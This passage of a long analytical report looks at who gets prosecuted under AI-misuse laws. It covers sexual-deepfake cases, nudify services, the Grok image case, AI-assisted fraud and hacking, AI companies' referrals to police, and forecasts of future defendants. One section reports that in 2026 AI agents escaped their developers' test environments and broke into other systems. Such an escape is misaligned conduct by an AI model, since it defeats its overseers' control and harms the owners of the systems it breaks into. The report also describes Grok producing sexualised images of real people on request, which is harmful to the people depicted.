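Even so, police cleared 1,462 of the 1,827 deepfake offences in the wider count (80%), meaning they found a suspect. This clearance rate can't be compared with the 4.8% charge rate for intimate images in England and Wales. A victim can often guess who had access to a picture from her private account, and a classmate's phone may contain the rest of the evidence. The missing responses therefore matter most when the offender is a stranger.

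Police have found ways to investigate without relying on the platforms. Since June 2025 they have been allowed to work undercover in cases with adult victims as well as children. In the year to October 2026 they ran 879 undercover investigations into online sex crime and identified 877 suspects through them, a quarter of the total. An undercover officer in Busan started the case against the Dongdaemun policeman. Police also caught 38 people suspected of running illegal sites and detained 16 of them (42%), compared with 4% of all suspects. Police can catch distributors when they put effort into finding them, but these 38 were only about one in ninety of the people caught.

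### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. The image can be real or a "digital forgery", meaning one that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Unlike South Korean law, the Act doesn't punish people who make a deepfake and keep it to themselves.

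If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years. If the person is a minor, prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate, harass, degrade or abuse the minor, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threats to publish are also a crime. For threats involving forgeries, the maximum is 18 months if the image shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor.

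The offence is the same whatever the offender's age, as Congress did not create a lighter one for juveniles like Colorado's for sexting. Congress did exempt people who publish images of themselves, and a similar clause in Maryland's statute would have protected S.K. Other exceptions cover police work, court proceedings, medical purposes and people who report an image or seek help. Images that already count as child pornography are also excluded, because older federal laws punish those much more severely. The new offence therefore mainly adds protection for minors whose fake pictures are nude but not sexually explicit enough for the older laws.

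Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can sue companies that don't comply and has opened a website for complaints. The rule helps victims who want an image removed but don't want a trial. Civil-liberties groups object that the Act has no specific penalty for false requests, and that companies facing a 48-hour deadline will tend to delete images before checking whether a request is valid. As with online-speech offences, how the rule is used will depend largely on who complains.

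### The first federal defendants

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images. He sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father, and he demanded nude pictures from victims' mothers. His threats mentioned victims' home addresses. The ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* reported that three of the women were former partners. Strahler also put the faces of boys from his community into fake videos of child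 sexual abuse.

The new law added little to this case. Strahler's conduct began more than five months before the Act existed, and police arrested him about a month after it took effect. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, as well as publishing digital forgeries. The child-abuse-image offence alone carries up to 20 years in prison, ten times the maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult. Victims knew him and reported him to their local police, who passed the case to the FBI. He had not been sentenced when prosecutors announced the plea.

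The next publicised arrests came in May 2026, when federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, in separate cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Prosecutors allege that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women, as well as hundreds of images of people who were not public figures. The women in the albums included actresses, singers and politicians. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

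Prosecutors did not accuse either man of threatening or contacting the women. Without the Act, prosecutors would have struggled to find a federal charge, because stalking laws require a campaign against a particular victim. These cases are therefore better evidence than Strahler's that the new offence can be used against people whom older laws missed. They also fit Jackson's advice to prosecutors, since the alleged harm was large and the albums were public.

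Three defendants are too few to show what a typical defendant is like. All three are adult men, but federal prosecutors rarely charge minors. Press releases cover only the cases that prosecutors want to publicise, and a full count would require searching court records in all 94 federal districts. If American police caught suspects at South Korea's rate per head, they would catch more than 9,000 a year. Enforcement on that scale would have to come from the states, where schools and local police deal with most of the teenagers involved.

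### School cases

In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two boys at a private school made 347 fake nude images and videos of 60 girls, taking the girls' faces from social media and school photographs. Someone reported them through a state tip line in November 2023, but the school did not tell the police, who began investigating only in mid-2024. That December the district attorney charged each boy in juvenile court with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, along with other offences. The state had just passed a law expressly covering AI-made images, but it came too late for this case, so prosecutors used existing offences for child abuse images. The boys later admitted the main charges, and a judge put them on probation.

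In December 2023, Miami police arrested two boys aged 13 and 14 for allegedly sharing AI-made nude pictures of classmates aged 12 and 13. The year before, Florida had made it a felony to share altered sexual images without consent. The arrests, possibly the first of their kind in the country, received wide coverage, but the outcome did not. This is common when the defendants are children, so the public hears about the felony charge but not about any milder order that may follow.

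In August 2025 a 13-year-old girl in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, told staff at her middle school that boys were sharing AI-made nude images of her and her friends. The pictures were on Snapchat, where messages disappear after viewing, and the adults could not find them. On the bus home she hit a boy she saw showing one to another pupil. The school district expelled her and sent her to an alternative school for more than two months. The sheriff's office later charged two boys under a new state law on AI-made images, and decided not to charge the girl over the fight.

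Police did not use the deepfake law against the girl, so this is not strictly misdirected enforcement. But the school dealt first with the more visible offence. Dozens of pupils could describe the fight, while investigators took weeks to collect evidence of the images. Another girl who heard about the expulsion would have a reason to stay quiet, much as S.K.'s case gave girls in Maryland a reason not to report a sext.

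In 2023, schoolboys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude images of more than 20 girls they knew. In July 2024, a youth court gave 15 of them a year's probation and ordered them to take classes on equality and the responsible use of technology. Others were under 14, Spain's age of criminal responsibility, so they did not go to court.

The boys in Lancaster and Almendralejo did serious harm to many girls, and most legislators who voted for deepfake laws after 2023 must have known that pupils make such images. Charging these boys is therefore easier to defend than charging S.K., who sent her friends a video of herself. It is harder to say whether 59 felony counts were proportionate for boys whom the court then put on probation.

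### Raffaela Spone and the video nobody showed to be fake

Police can also accuse someone of making a deepfake when the image or video is not one. In March 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, alleged that Raffaela Spone, the mother of a teenage cheerleader, had used deepfake technology to make her daughter's rivals appear to be naked, drinking and vaping. News organisations around the world repeated the story. The evidence included a short video of one of the girls vaping, which she said was fake.

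Specialists who examined the clip for journalists thought it was probably genuine, because an amateur in 2021 would have found it very hard to convincingly fake a face half hidden by vapour. The police had not done a thorough forensic test. Within two months prosecutors said they could not prove the video was a deepfake and stopped relying on the claim. In March 2022 a jury convicted Spone of misdemeanour harassment over anonymous messages she had sent about the girls.

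The harassment charges did not depend on AI, so Spone would probably have faced them anyway. But the accusation about the video made her infamous, and it rested largely on a teenager's denial and an officer's impression. Convincing fakes have since become far easier to make, so the claim that a video is fake is more plausible, and people embarrassed by a real video have more reason to say it is fake. A court that hears such a claim needs proof of how the video was made, and that proof may be on a device that police have not seized.

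### Britain's offences of making and requesting

In England and Wales, where sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime, two more offences took effect on 6 February 2026. One is intentionally creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The other is asking someone else to create one, even if that person is abroad or never does so. Neither offence requires an intent to distribute the image or cause distress. Images of children fall under the older law on indecent photographs.

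Prosecutors could use the request offence against the British equivalent of the 112 Korean buyers, because posting an order on a forum leaves a written record. Making an image on a phone and never sharing it leaves much less evidence. Police will mostly discover such images when they search a device for another reason, perhaps because its owner is stalking the person in the picture.

The government keeps no central record of deepfake cases, so there are no national figures to compare with the new offences. The best-known British cases came before those offences. In April 2025 a court jailed Brandon Tyler, a 26-year-old from Essex, for five years. He had posted deepfakes of 20 women and girls he knew, often with their names and phone numbers, on a forum that glorified rape. Prosecutors charged him with sharing intimate images and harassment. In October 2024 Hugh Nelson, 27, from Bolton, was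 sentenced to 18 years for child-abuse images, many of which he had made with AI software from ordinary photographs. Customers, some of whom knew the children, had sent him the photographs.

### Suppliers of tools and platforms

Nelson and the Korean seller supplied finished images. Companies that run "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, are less directly involved with the victim. They may never see the picture, and many hide their ownership behind foreign companies. Prosecutors rarely charge them, and most legal action against them has been civil.

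In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under consumer-protection law. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or blocked users in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. Meta sued a Hong Kong company over advertisements for its nudify app. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of ClothOff, an app that a classmate had allegedly used on her picture when she was 14. Civil suits require less proof than prosecutions and can shut down a site without anyone being in custody, but the operator can reopen under another name.

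The Grok case involved a company with a known owner and offices that police could visit. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

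The European Commission, California's attorney general and Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened investigations within weeks. French prosecutors went further because they were already running a criminal investigation into X. They searched its Paris office in February 2026 and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, for an interview. X denied wrongdoing.

Police could identify some of the users who typed the requests more easily than they could prove what the company's managers knew, because many users posted under their own accounts, where anyone could see both the request and the result. In England the creation offence was not in force in January, although sharing was already illegal. Prosecuting thousands of users would be possible in principle, as Danish police showed with their thousand suspects, but it would leave the tool in place.

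Legislators have therefore begun to regulate the tools. An EU ban on AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, which authorities enforce by fining companies, so a breach is not a crime. British ministers announced in December 2025 that they would make it a crime to create or supply a nudification tool. The Take It Down Act puts duties on platforms that host images, but does not make it a crime to supply the software.

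Courts have convicted people who sold deepfakes, including Nelson, but there is no well-documented criminal conviction for operating a general nudify service. A small prosecution could have gone unnoticed outside the country where it happened. The boys in Lancaster, Miami and Almendralejo all relied on other people's software to make their pictures, and none of the publicised cases against them led to charges against the software's suppliers.

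## AI-assisted fraud and hacking: which laws are used and against whom

Deepfake laws filled a gap because many older offences did not cover fake sexual pictures of adults. Fraud and hacking were already crimes whatever tool the offender used, and prosecutors relied on those existing offences in the best-known AI cases from 2024 to 2026.

### Japan's malware conviction and teenage hackers

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, 25, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. He was the first person in Japan convicted over criminal use of the technology, according to *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024). Prosecutors asked for four years in prison. The court imposed three, suspended for four years, so he would stay free unless he reoffended.

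Hayashi was reportedly unemployed and told a news agency that he made the code in under six hours, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*. "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI," he told police. He does not appear to have used the program on anyone, but Japan's criminal code punishes making malware even if nobody uses it. The court therefore needed no AI offence to convict him, even though asking a chatbot for help was the only unusual thing he did.

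The other Japanese suspects were mostly schoolboys. In early 2025 police arrested three pupils aged 14 to 16 over the hacking of the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reported that they had allegedly bought more than 3 billion stolen logins, opened phone lines with a program they wrote with ChatGPT's help, and resold the lines for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). In December police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over the theft of about 7.25 million membership records from an internet-café chain. He admitted it and said finding weaknesses in systems was fun, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). In July 2026 police arrested an alleged accomplice, 18, who denies parts of the accusation. The first boy's case was still before a juvenile court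 at the time (Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026)).

The youngest suspect to act alone was 15 when police arrested him in 2026. He had allegedly cancelled 46,812 accounts on an animation streaming service and had been programming since about the fourth grade, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. He changed his internet address about 30 times during the attack. After the company reported it, police still identified him from communication records, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026).

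These cases only partly support the idea that AI turns unskilled people into hackers. Hayashi fits that idea, but he seems to have harmed nobody. At least two of the boys could find security weaknesses themselves and used ChatGPT to write programs faster. They look more like the skilled young minority among Britain's convicted hackers than the older, low-skilled majority.

### Cases in other countries

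In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a 52-year-old musician from North Carolina, with fraud and money laundering. They alleged that he used automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $10 million in royalties. In December 2025 police in Ghana arrested Frederick Kumi, a 31-year-old social-media personality, on American charges that he helped run romance scams in which fraudsters used AI to pose as other people.

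In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people, some of them recent graduates in digital media, over a romance scam that used deepfakes and took about $46 million. This was separate from the city's better-known deepfake fraud, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

Two American cases involved insiders. Dazhon Darien, the athletic director of a Maryland high school, used AI to clone the voice of his principal, who had been looking into his conduct, and made a fake recording of racist remarks. The recording spread online, and the principal received threats. In Virginia, prosecutors charged twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter over the destruction of federal databases that followed their firing by a government contractor. One brother allegedly asked an AI tool how to cover the tracks. Both had served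 prison sentences for an earlier hacking case.

| Case | Main law or charge | Age and skill | Relation to victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayashi, Japan | Making malware | 25, low | No known victim | Three years, suspended |
| Rakuten Mobile, Japan | Unauthorised-access law | 14 to 16, some skill | Strangers | Arrested; no outcome published |
| Internet cafés, Japan | Unauthorised access, obstruction of business | 17 and 18, the younger skilled | Strangers | Younger boy sent to juvenile court |
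| Streaming service, Japan | Unauthorised-access law | 15, skilled | Stranger | Arrested |
| Romance scam, Hong Kong | Conspiracy to defraud | 21 to 34, mixed | Strangers | 27 arrested |
| Smith, US | Wire fraud, money laundering | 52, musician | Supplied songs to the platforms | Indicted |
| Kumi, US and Ghana | Wire fraud, money laundering | 31, no known technical skill | Stranger | Arrested in Ghana |
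| Darien, US | Disturbing school activities | 31, low | Employee | Four months in jail |
| Akhter brothers, US | Computer fraud and related charges | 34, skilled | Former employees | Arrested |

Neither police nor prosecutors used an AI-specific offence in any of the nine cases, which involved 39 suspects, or in Steve Kramer's prosecution over the imitation of President Biden's voice. These are publicised cases, not a sample, and they probably leave out many ordinary frauds in which nobody mentioned that the offender had used a chatbot. Several of the offences also predate any relevant AI law. The best-known British prosecutions involving AI, such as Hugh Nelson's, concerned sexual images, so Britain adds little evidence on fraud or hacking.

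In five of the nine cases the victims were strangers, more than the selection model would suggest. But most of those victims were companies, which keep access records and have staff who can give them to police. The suspects in the Japanese and Hong Kong cases also lived within reach of the police investigating them. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an unknown person who attacked Mexican government agencies for about a month and took a huge amount of tax and voter data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned the accounts involved, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, but banning an account does not identify the person using it.

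### Do prosecutors need new offences?

Prosecutors mostly do not need new laws for AI-assisted fraud. American wire fraud law covers any scheme to get money by deception that uses electronic communications, so it applies whether an offender on the phone uses their own voice or a cloned one. England's Fraud Act 2006 also covers false statements made to a machine, which would include a deepfake that fools a bank's face check. Computer-misuse laws likewise punish unauthorised access regardless of how the offender's program was written.

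Darien's case shows that the law can leave a gap when someone clones a voice for a purpose other than taking money. He did it to ruin a man's reputation, and the offence he was eventually convicted of, a misdemeanour about disturbing schools, carried at most six months. The local prosecutor said state law needed updating. An offence of harmful impersonation would have fitted the conduct better, but it would not need to mention AI, since a skilled impressionist could do the same damage.

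Hacks that nobody ordered are harder to prosecute. In 2026 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from their developers' test environments and broke into other systems. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer-protection rules or a new federal law against the companies, and that existing law may give no clear answer (see also ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). Prosecutors cannot charge a program, and a developer who did not want the agent to attack anyone lacks the intent that the Act's main offence requires. Legislators who want to punish careless testing will need a law that specifically covers it, and the defendants would be companies and engineers.

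In 2024, Utah's legislature passed a law under which a person can be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI or intentionally prompt an AI to commit it. This blocks the defence that the AI committed the offence, but it adds no penalty and does not cover developers whose AI agents act unexpectedly.

### Heavier sentences for using AI

In a February 2024 speech at Oxford (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*), Lisa Monaco, then the US Justice Department's second-ranking official, said existing laws would "always apply" to crimes committed with AI. She compared AI to a firearm, which makes a crime more dangerous and brings a heavier sentence. She said federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where misuse of AI made an offence "significantly more dangerous", and the department would ask for changes to the sentencing rules if they proved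 inadequate.

A law firm complained in a commentary on JD Supra that the speech gave little guidance on how this would work and that courts might not agree. There is no public count of sentences that rose for this reason. The department's website now marks the speech as archived and possibly outdated, so the speech is weak evidence of what prosecutors do today.

Some legislatures have written higher penalties for AI-assisted crime into law. Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, lets judges add up to a third to a sentence if the offender used AI as an insidious means, or if the AI made it harder for the victim to resist or made the consequences worse. In 2025, Pennsylvania made it a misdemeanour to pass off a forged digital likeness as genuine with intent to defraud or injure, and a felony when the forgery is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. New Hampshire made harmful deepfakes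 a felony from January 2025, but the harm must be aimed at the person depicted, so the law does not clearly cover the usual voice-clone scam, in which a fraudster imitates a grandson to defraud his grandmother.

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in Congress in November 2025, would raise the maximum fine for some frauds committed with AI to $2 million. Another bill, the QUIET Act, would double penalties for robocallers who use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud.

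The best argument for heavier sentences is that AI increases the scale of fraud. A fraudster with a chatbot can hold hundreds of conversations at once in languages he does not speak, and a higher penalty might deter people who now find the crime easy. Monaco thought that penalties should increase with the danger. Opponents can answer that federal fraud sentences already rise with the money lost and the number of victims, so an offender who used AI to defraud more people would be punished twice for the larger scale. The federal sentencing guidelines have also long included an increase for sophisticated methods.

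The comparison with guns is also weak because a gun makes any robbery more likely to end in a death, while AI may only have corrected the spelling in a scam email. As more people use AI for all their writing, a sentencing increase for using it will apply to nearly every fraudster and stop distinguishing the dangerous ones. Monaco's phrase "significantly more dangerous" is meant to prevent this, and Italy's three conditions are more precise, but both leave a lot to the discretion of prosecutors and judges. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

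Raising a maximum sentence has little effect on plea bargaining when ordinary sentences are far below it, as they are for wire fraud, whose maximum is already 20 years. Adding levels under the federal sentencing guidelines matters more. For a first offender at level 20, two more levels raise the recommended range from 33–41 months to 41–51 months. A prosecutor could offer to leave out the AI allegation in return for a guilty plea, and so lower the bottom of the recommended range by eight months.

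A mandatory addition would give prosecutors far more leverage. The main federal gun law requires judges to add at least five years to the sentence for the crime itself. Aggravated identity theft already adds two years in the same way, and a fraudster who uses AI to impersonate a real person may well be guilty of it. Prosecutors therefore have a strong threat without any new law. If they drop AI allegations in plea bargains, conviction records will show fewer AI crimes than the police investigated.

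Heavier penalties for using AI are easiest to obtain against people who leave a record of what they asked the AI to do. A saved conversation can prove both that the defendant used AI and what he intended. An offender who deletes everything, or whose computer police never find, is unlikely to face the heavier penalty.

### How AI companies find suspects

Companies that run chatbots on their own servers can keep records of what users ask. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag suspicious ChatGPT accounts, trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and the company may close the account. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more closely. It notifies police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target or a time. Most enforcement, including most bans for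 violence, involves only the company and the user.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. It did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests, or any earlier figure for comparison (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. One news report it cited concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies guilt and says investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

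If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child. But a person who types violent thoughts into a chatbot may be planning a crime, writing a story or having a breakdown. Until OpenAI publishes outcomes, nobody can check how often its staff judge correctly. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

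This policy is about violence, so it tells us little about fraud and hacking, where the companies mostly ban accounts and publish case studies. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI's bans on romance scammers and people posing as law firms. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". The operations covered in that report, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed hacking tools, according to Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A year earlier, Anthropic had found someone using Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. It thought the culprit was one person outside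 the United States, Gizmodo reported. The offenders in these case studies are much more like the ones legislators fear than the people in the table are, and many are beyond the reach of American and British courts.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million closed accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the closures and won 42,000, about one in nine. The number of closed accounts is not a count of criminals, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or connecting from countries it does not serve, and one spammer may open thousands of accounts.

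American law requires online companies to report apparent child-abuse images to a national clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, a rate more than 300 times that of its referrals over violence. The first large group of suspects that AI companies identify to police will therefore probably be people who uploaded or asked for such images, although many reports may concern the same person or a user abroad.

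Police can also ask for records once they have a suspect or an account name. OpenAI says it hands over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The table shows the government requests OpenAI received.

| Period | Account details | Conversations and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
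| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Total requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half, though the number is still tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations but only one of the ten emergency requests. It does not publish the offences under investigation, so outsiders can't tell how many requests concerned fraud or hacking.

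Several developers publish AI models for anyone to download, and no company has a record of what people ask a model running on their own computer. Suppose 1,000 people commit fraud with AI, half through a chatbot company and half with a private model, and police identify 4% of the first group and 1% of the second. Police would find 20 chatbot users and five private users, so chatbot users would be half of the offenders but 80% of the suspects. These rates are invented, but chatbot users would probably be overrepresented among suspects if company records help police at all.

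Running an AI model privately takes more effort and often better equipment, so the offenders missing from company records are likely to be more skilled or better organised on average, though skilled groups also use Claude and ChatGPT for convenience. A private user can still be caught through a bank transfer, a victim's records or an informant, and a seized computer may contain everything the company would have stored. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, notes that AI does not cover up all of an offender's mistakes.

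## A forecast of whom AI-misuse laws will reach

A forecaster with little data on a new law can start from a comparison class, a group of similar past cases with known results. The closest classes are sexting and intimate-image cases for sexual deepfakes, online-speech cases for election deepfakes, and computer-misuse cases for AI-assisted hacking. The forecaster can then use the selection model to identify which steps AI changes. For example, a voice-cloning tool lets a stranger commit more frauds but does not make that stranger easier to bring to court.

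### Checking the method on the first deepfake cases

The table compares what the older evidence suggested about sexual deepfakes with what happened in South Korea and in the first American cases.

| Suggested by older cases | South Korea | First American cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most defendants know the victim | Probably, though police publish no breakdown | Yes in the school cases and Strahler's; no for Shannon and Hernandez | Mostly right |
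| Most are former partners | No, most are teenagers | Only Strahler, and only for some victims | Wrong |
| Minors are a minority | 59% to 81% of suspects are teenagers | All the school defendants, none of the federal ones | Wrong |
| Few are foreign or hard to trace | Probably | All three federal defendants lived in the US | Right |
| Prosecutors rely on older offences | No figures | Yes for Strahler and Lancaster; no for Shannon and Hernandez | Mixed |
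| Some of the people a law protects face charges | No publicised case | No publicised case | Wrong so far |

Predictions from the older evidence were right or mostly right twice, wrong three times and half right once. The third row uses the American sexting survey by Wolak and colleagues, in which about 43% of cases with an arrest involved only minors. The Korean figures count 18- and 19-year-olds as teenagers, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

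The errors about former partners and minors have the same cause. The person who shares a real intimate picture is usually a partner or someone the partner sent it to, but a classmate can make a sexual deepfake with only a school photograph. The last error arose because a teenager who sexts makes the illegal picture herself, and a deepfake victim does not. Sexting cases therefore better predict defendants' ages, while intimate-image cases better predict problems with victims withdrawing and police lacking evidence.

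Strahler's sentence supports the row on older offences. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years, so most of the sentence almost certainly came from the other offences. Local police had first charged him with misdemeanours, and he kept harassing women after his release.

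This check favors the method, because anyone who already knows the results can choose predictions that come out well. A few people wrote about the likely defendants earlier. *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic* (Williams, 2024) described minors as all too frequently both the victims and the perpetrators. Cases in American schools had already made the news, so this was partly an observation rather than a forecast, but it has held up.

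Cases from the second half of 2026 are also mixed. Police in Henderson, Kentucky, put a middle-school pupil in juvenile detention over nude images of two minors (Adams, *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images*, 2026). In North Carolina, a teenager faces several sexual-exploitation charges over pictures of girls (Littlehales, *Parents*, 2026). Another man received two years and two months for deepfakes of his sister-in-law (Talker News, *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law*, 2026). But the FBI has accused a Connecticut man of altering photographs of pupils several hundred miles away, in the Penn-Trafford district of Pennsylvania (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Photos of Penn-Trafford students altered to create ‘inappropriate and explicit images’*, 2026).

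### Twelve forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements based on the comparison classes. If they are sound, two or three of the twelve forecasts should fail. Six failures would be strong evidence against the method.

| Law | Forecast | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, South Korea | Teenagers are 40% to 65% of the suspects police catch in 2028 | 80% | A police figure outside that range |
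| Sexual deepfakes, England and Wales | Fewer than two-thirds of the adults charged by the end of 2028 are former partners of the victim | 75% | A prosecutors' sample showing two-thirds or more |
| Sexual deepfakes, US states | Most people charged by the end of 2028, including in juvenile court, are under 18 | 60% | Court records from several large states showing mostly adults |
| Take It Down Act | At least 90% of federal defendants by the end of 2028 are adults | 95% | More than one in ten is a minor |
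| Election deepfakes, US | State prosecutors charge fewer than 50 people under election-deepfake laws by the end of 2028 | 90% | Fifty or more defendants |
| Political deepfakes, Bangladesh | Officials, police and ruling-party supporters bring at least half of the cases with a known complainant by the end of 2028 | 70% | A count like Riaz's showing less than half |
| Heavier penalties for AI use, US | Most people who receive one by the end of 2029 are US residents convicted of fraud, impersonation or identity theft | 80% | Sentencing data showing mostly foreign residents or other crimes |
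| AI-assisted hacking | At least 70% of publicly reported arrests by the end of 2028 are of people living in the arresting country | 85% | A lower share in a broad list of cases |
| AI-assisted hacking | The median age of those arrested is under 25 | 65% | A median of 25 or more |
| AI-assisted hacking | At least half would count as low-skilled or unskilled on Crawford and Jensen's scale | 60% | Court records showing that most had developed skills |
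| Supply of abusive tools | Courts in the US, Britain and the EU convict fewer than 20 people of running a general nudify service by the end of 2029 | 80% | Twenty or more convictions |
| Duties on AI developers | No employee or executive of a major developer is convicted in the US or Britain by the end of 2028 over what a model did | 95% | One such conviction |

### Sexual deepfakes and the charge rate

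The teenage share of Korean suspects has fallen every year but more slowly each time, most recently from 62% to 59%. If it kept falling by three points a year, it would reach about 53% in 2028. A scandal in schools could raise it again, while better tracing of adult distributors could lower it faster.

In England and Wales, prosecutors must give weight to a suspect's youth, and police can record a crime without taking formal action, so adults will probably make up a larger share of defendants there than in South Korea. Most defendants will probably be a colleague, neighbour, relative or former partner of the victim, since victims can name such people. The share who are former partners will probably be lower than the 92% in the Crown Prosecution Service's sample, because a colleague can make a deepfake without having a private picture.

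The forecast for American states is among the least certain in the table and may be impossible to check. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren’t keeping up* (2025) found little information on what punishments young offenders received. Juvenile courts keep most of their records closed, and local officials have wide discretion.

Suppose police in England and Wales record 10,000 sexual-deepfake offences. At the 4.8% charge rate that Jones found for intimate-image offences, 480 would lead to a charge. At Cheshire's rate, the highest among the 25 forces, 1,040 would lead to a charge and 8,960 would not. The lowest rate would give 90 charges, but that estimate is weak because it comes from a force that brought only one charge. Devon and Cornwall's 3.0% rate, based on 41 charges, would give 300.

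The same rate may not hold for deepfakes, because strangers may commit more of the offences. In a hypothetical example, police bring charges in 7% of cases where the offender knows the victim and 1% of cases where the offender is a stranger. If strangers commit 4,000 of 10,000 offences, police bring 420 charges against people the victim knows and 40 against strangers, a rate of 4.6%. If strangers commit 8,000, police bring 140 charges against people the victim knows and 80 against strangers, a rate of 2.2%. The charge rate falls by more than half even though police handle each kind of case as before.

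Other differences could raise the charge rate. The victim never sent anyone a sexual picture, so officers have less reason to blame her and she may be more willing to continue with the case. Apps and payment services may have records of who made the image. Korean police found a suspect in 80% of their cases, which suggests that police can often identify offenders who are classmates of the victim. But many of those suspects would be children whom English police would warn or refer to education, so they would not count towards the charge rate.

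One defendant can also face many charges. Brandon Tyler alone posted deepfakes of 20 women and girls, so a few offenders like him could account for a large part of the 480 charges.

### Political deepfakes

American prosecutors have little reason to use election-deepfake laws. Courts have blocked or struck down some of them, few carry criminal penalties, and a jury acquitted Steve Kramer over the fake Biden calls. A prosecutor who charges a satirist also risks a constitutional challenge and bad publicity. The forecast would be wrong if a deepfake disrupted a close election and prosecutors charged everyone who knowingly spread it, which could include dozens of people who shared it under their own names.

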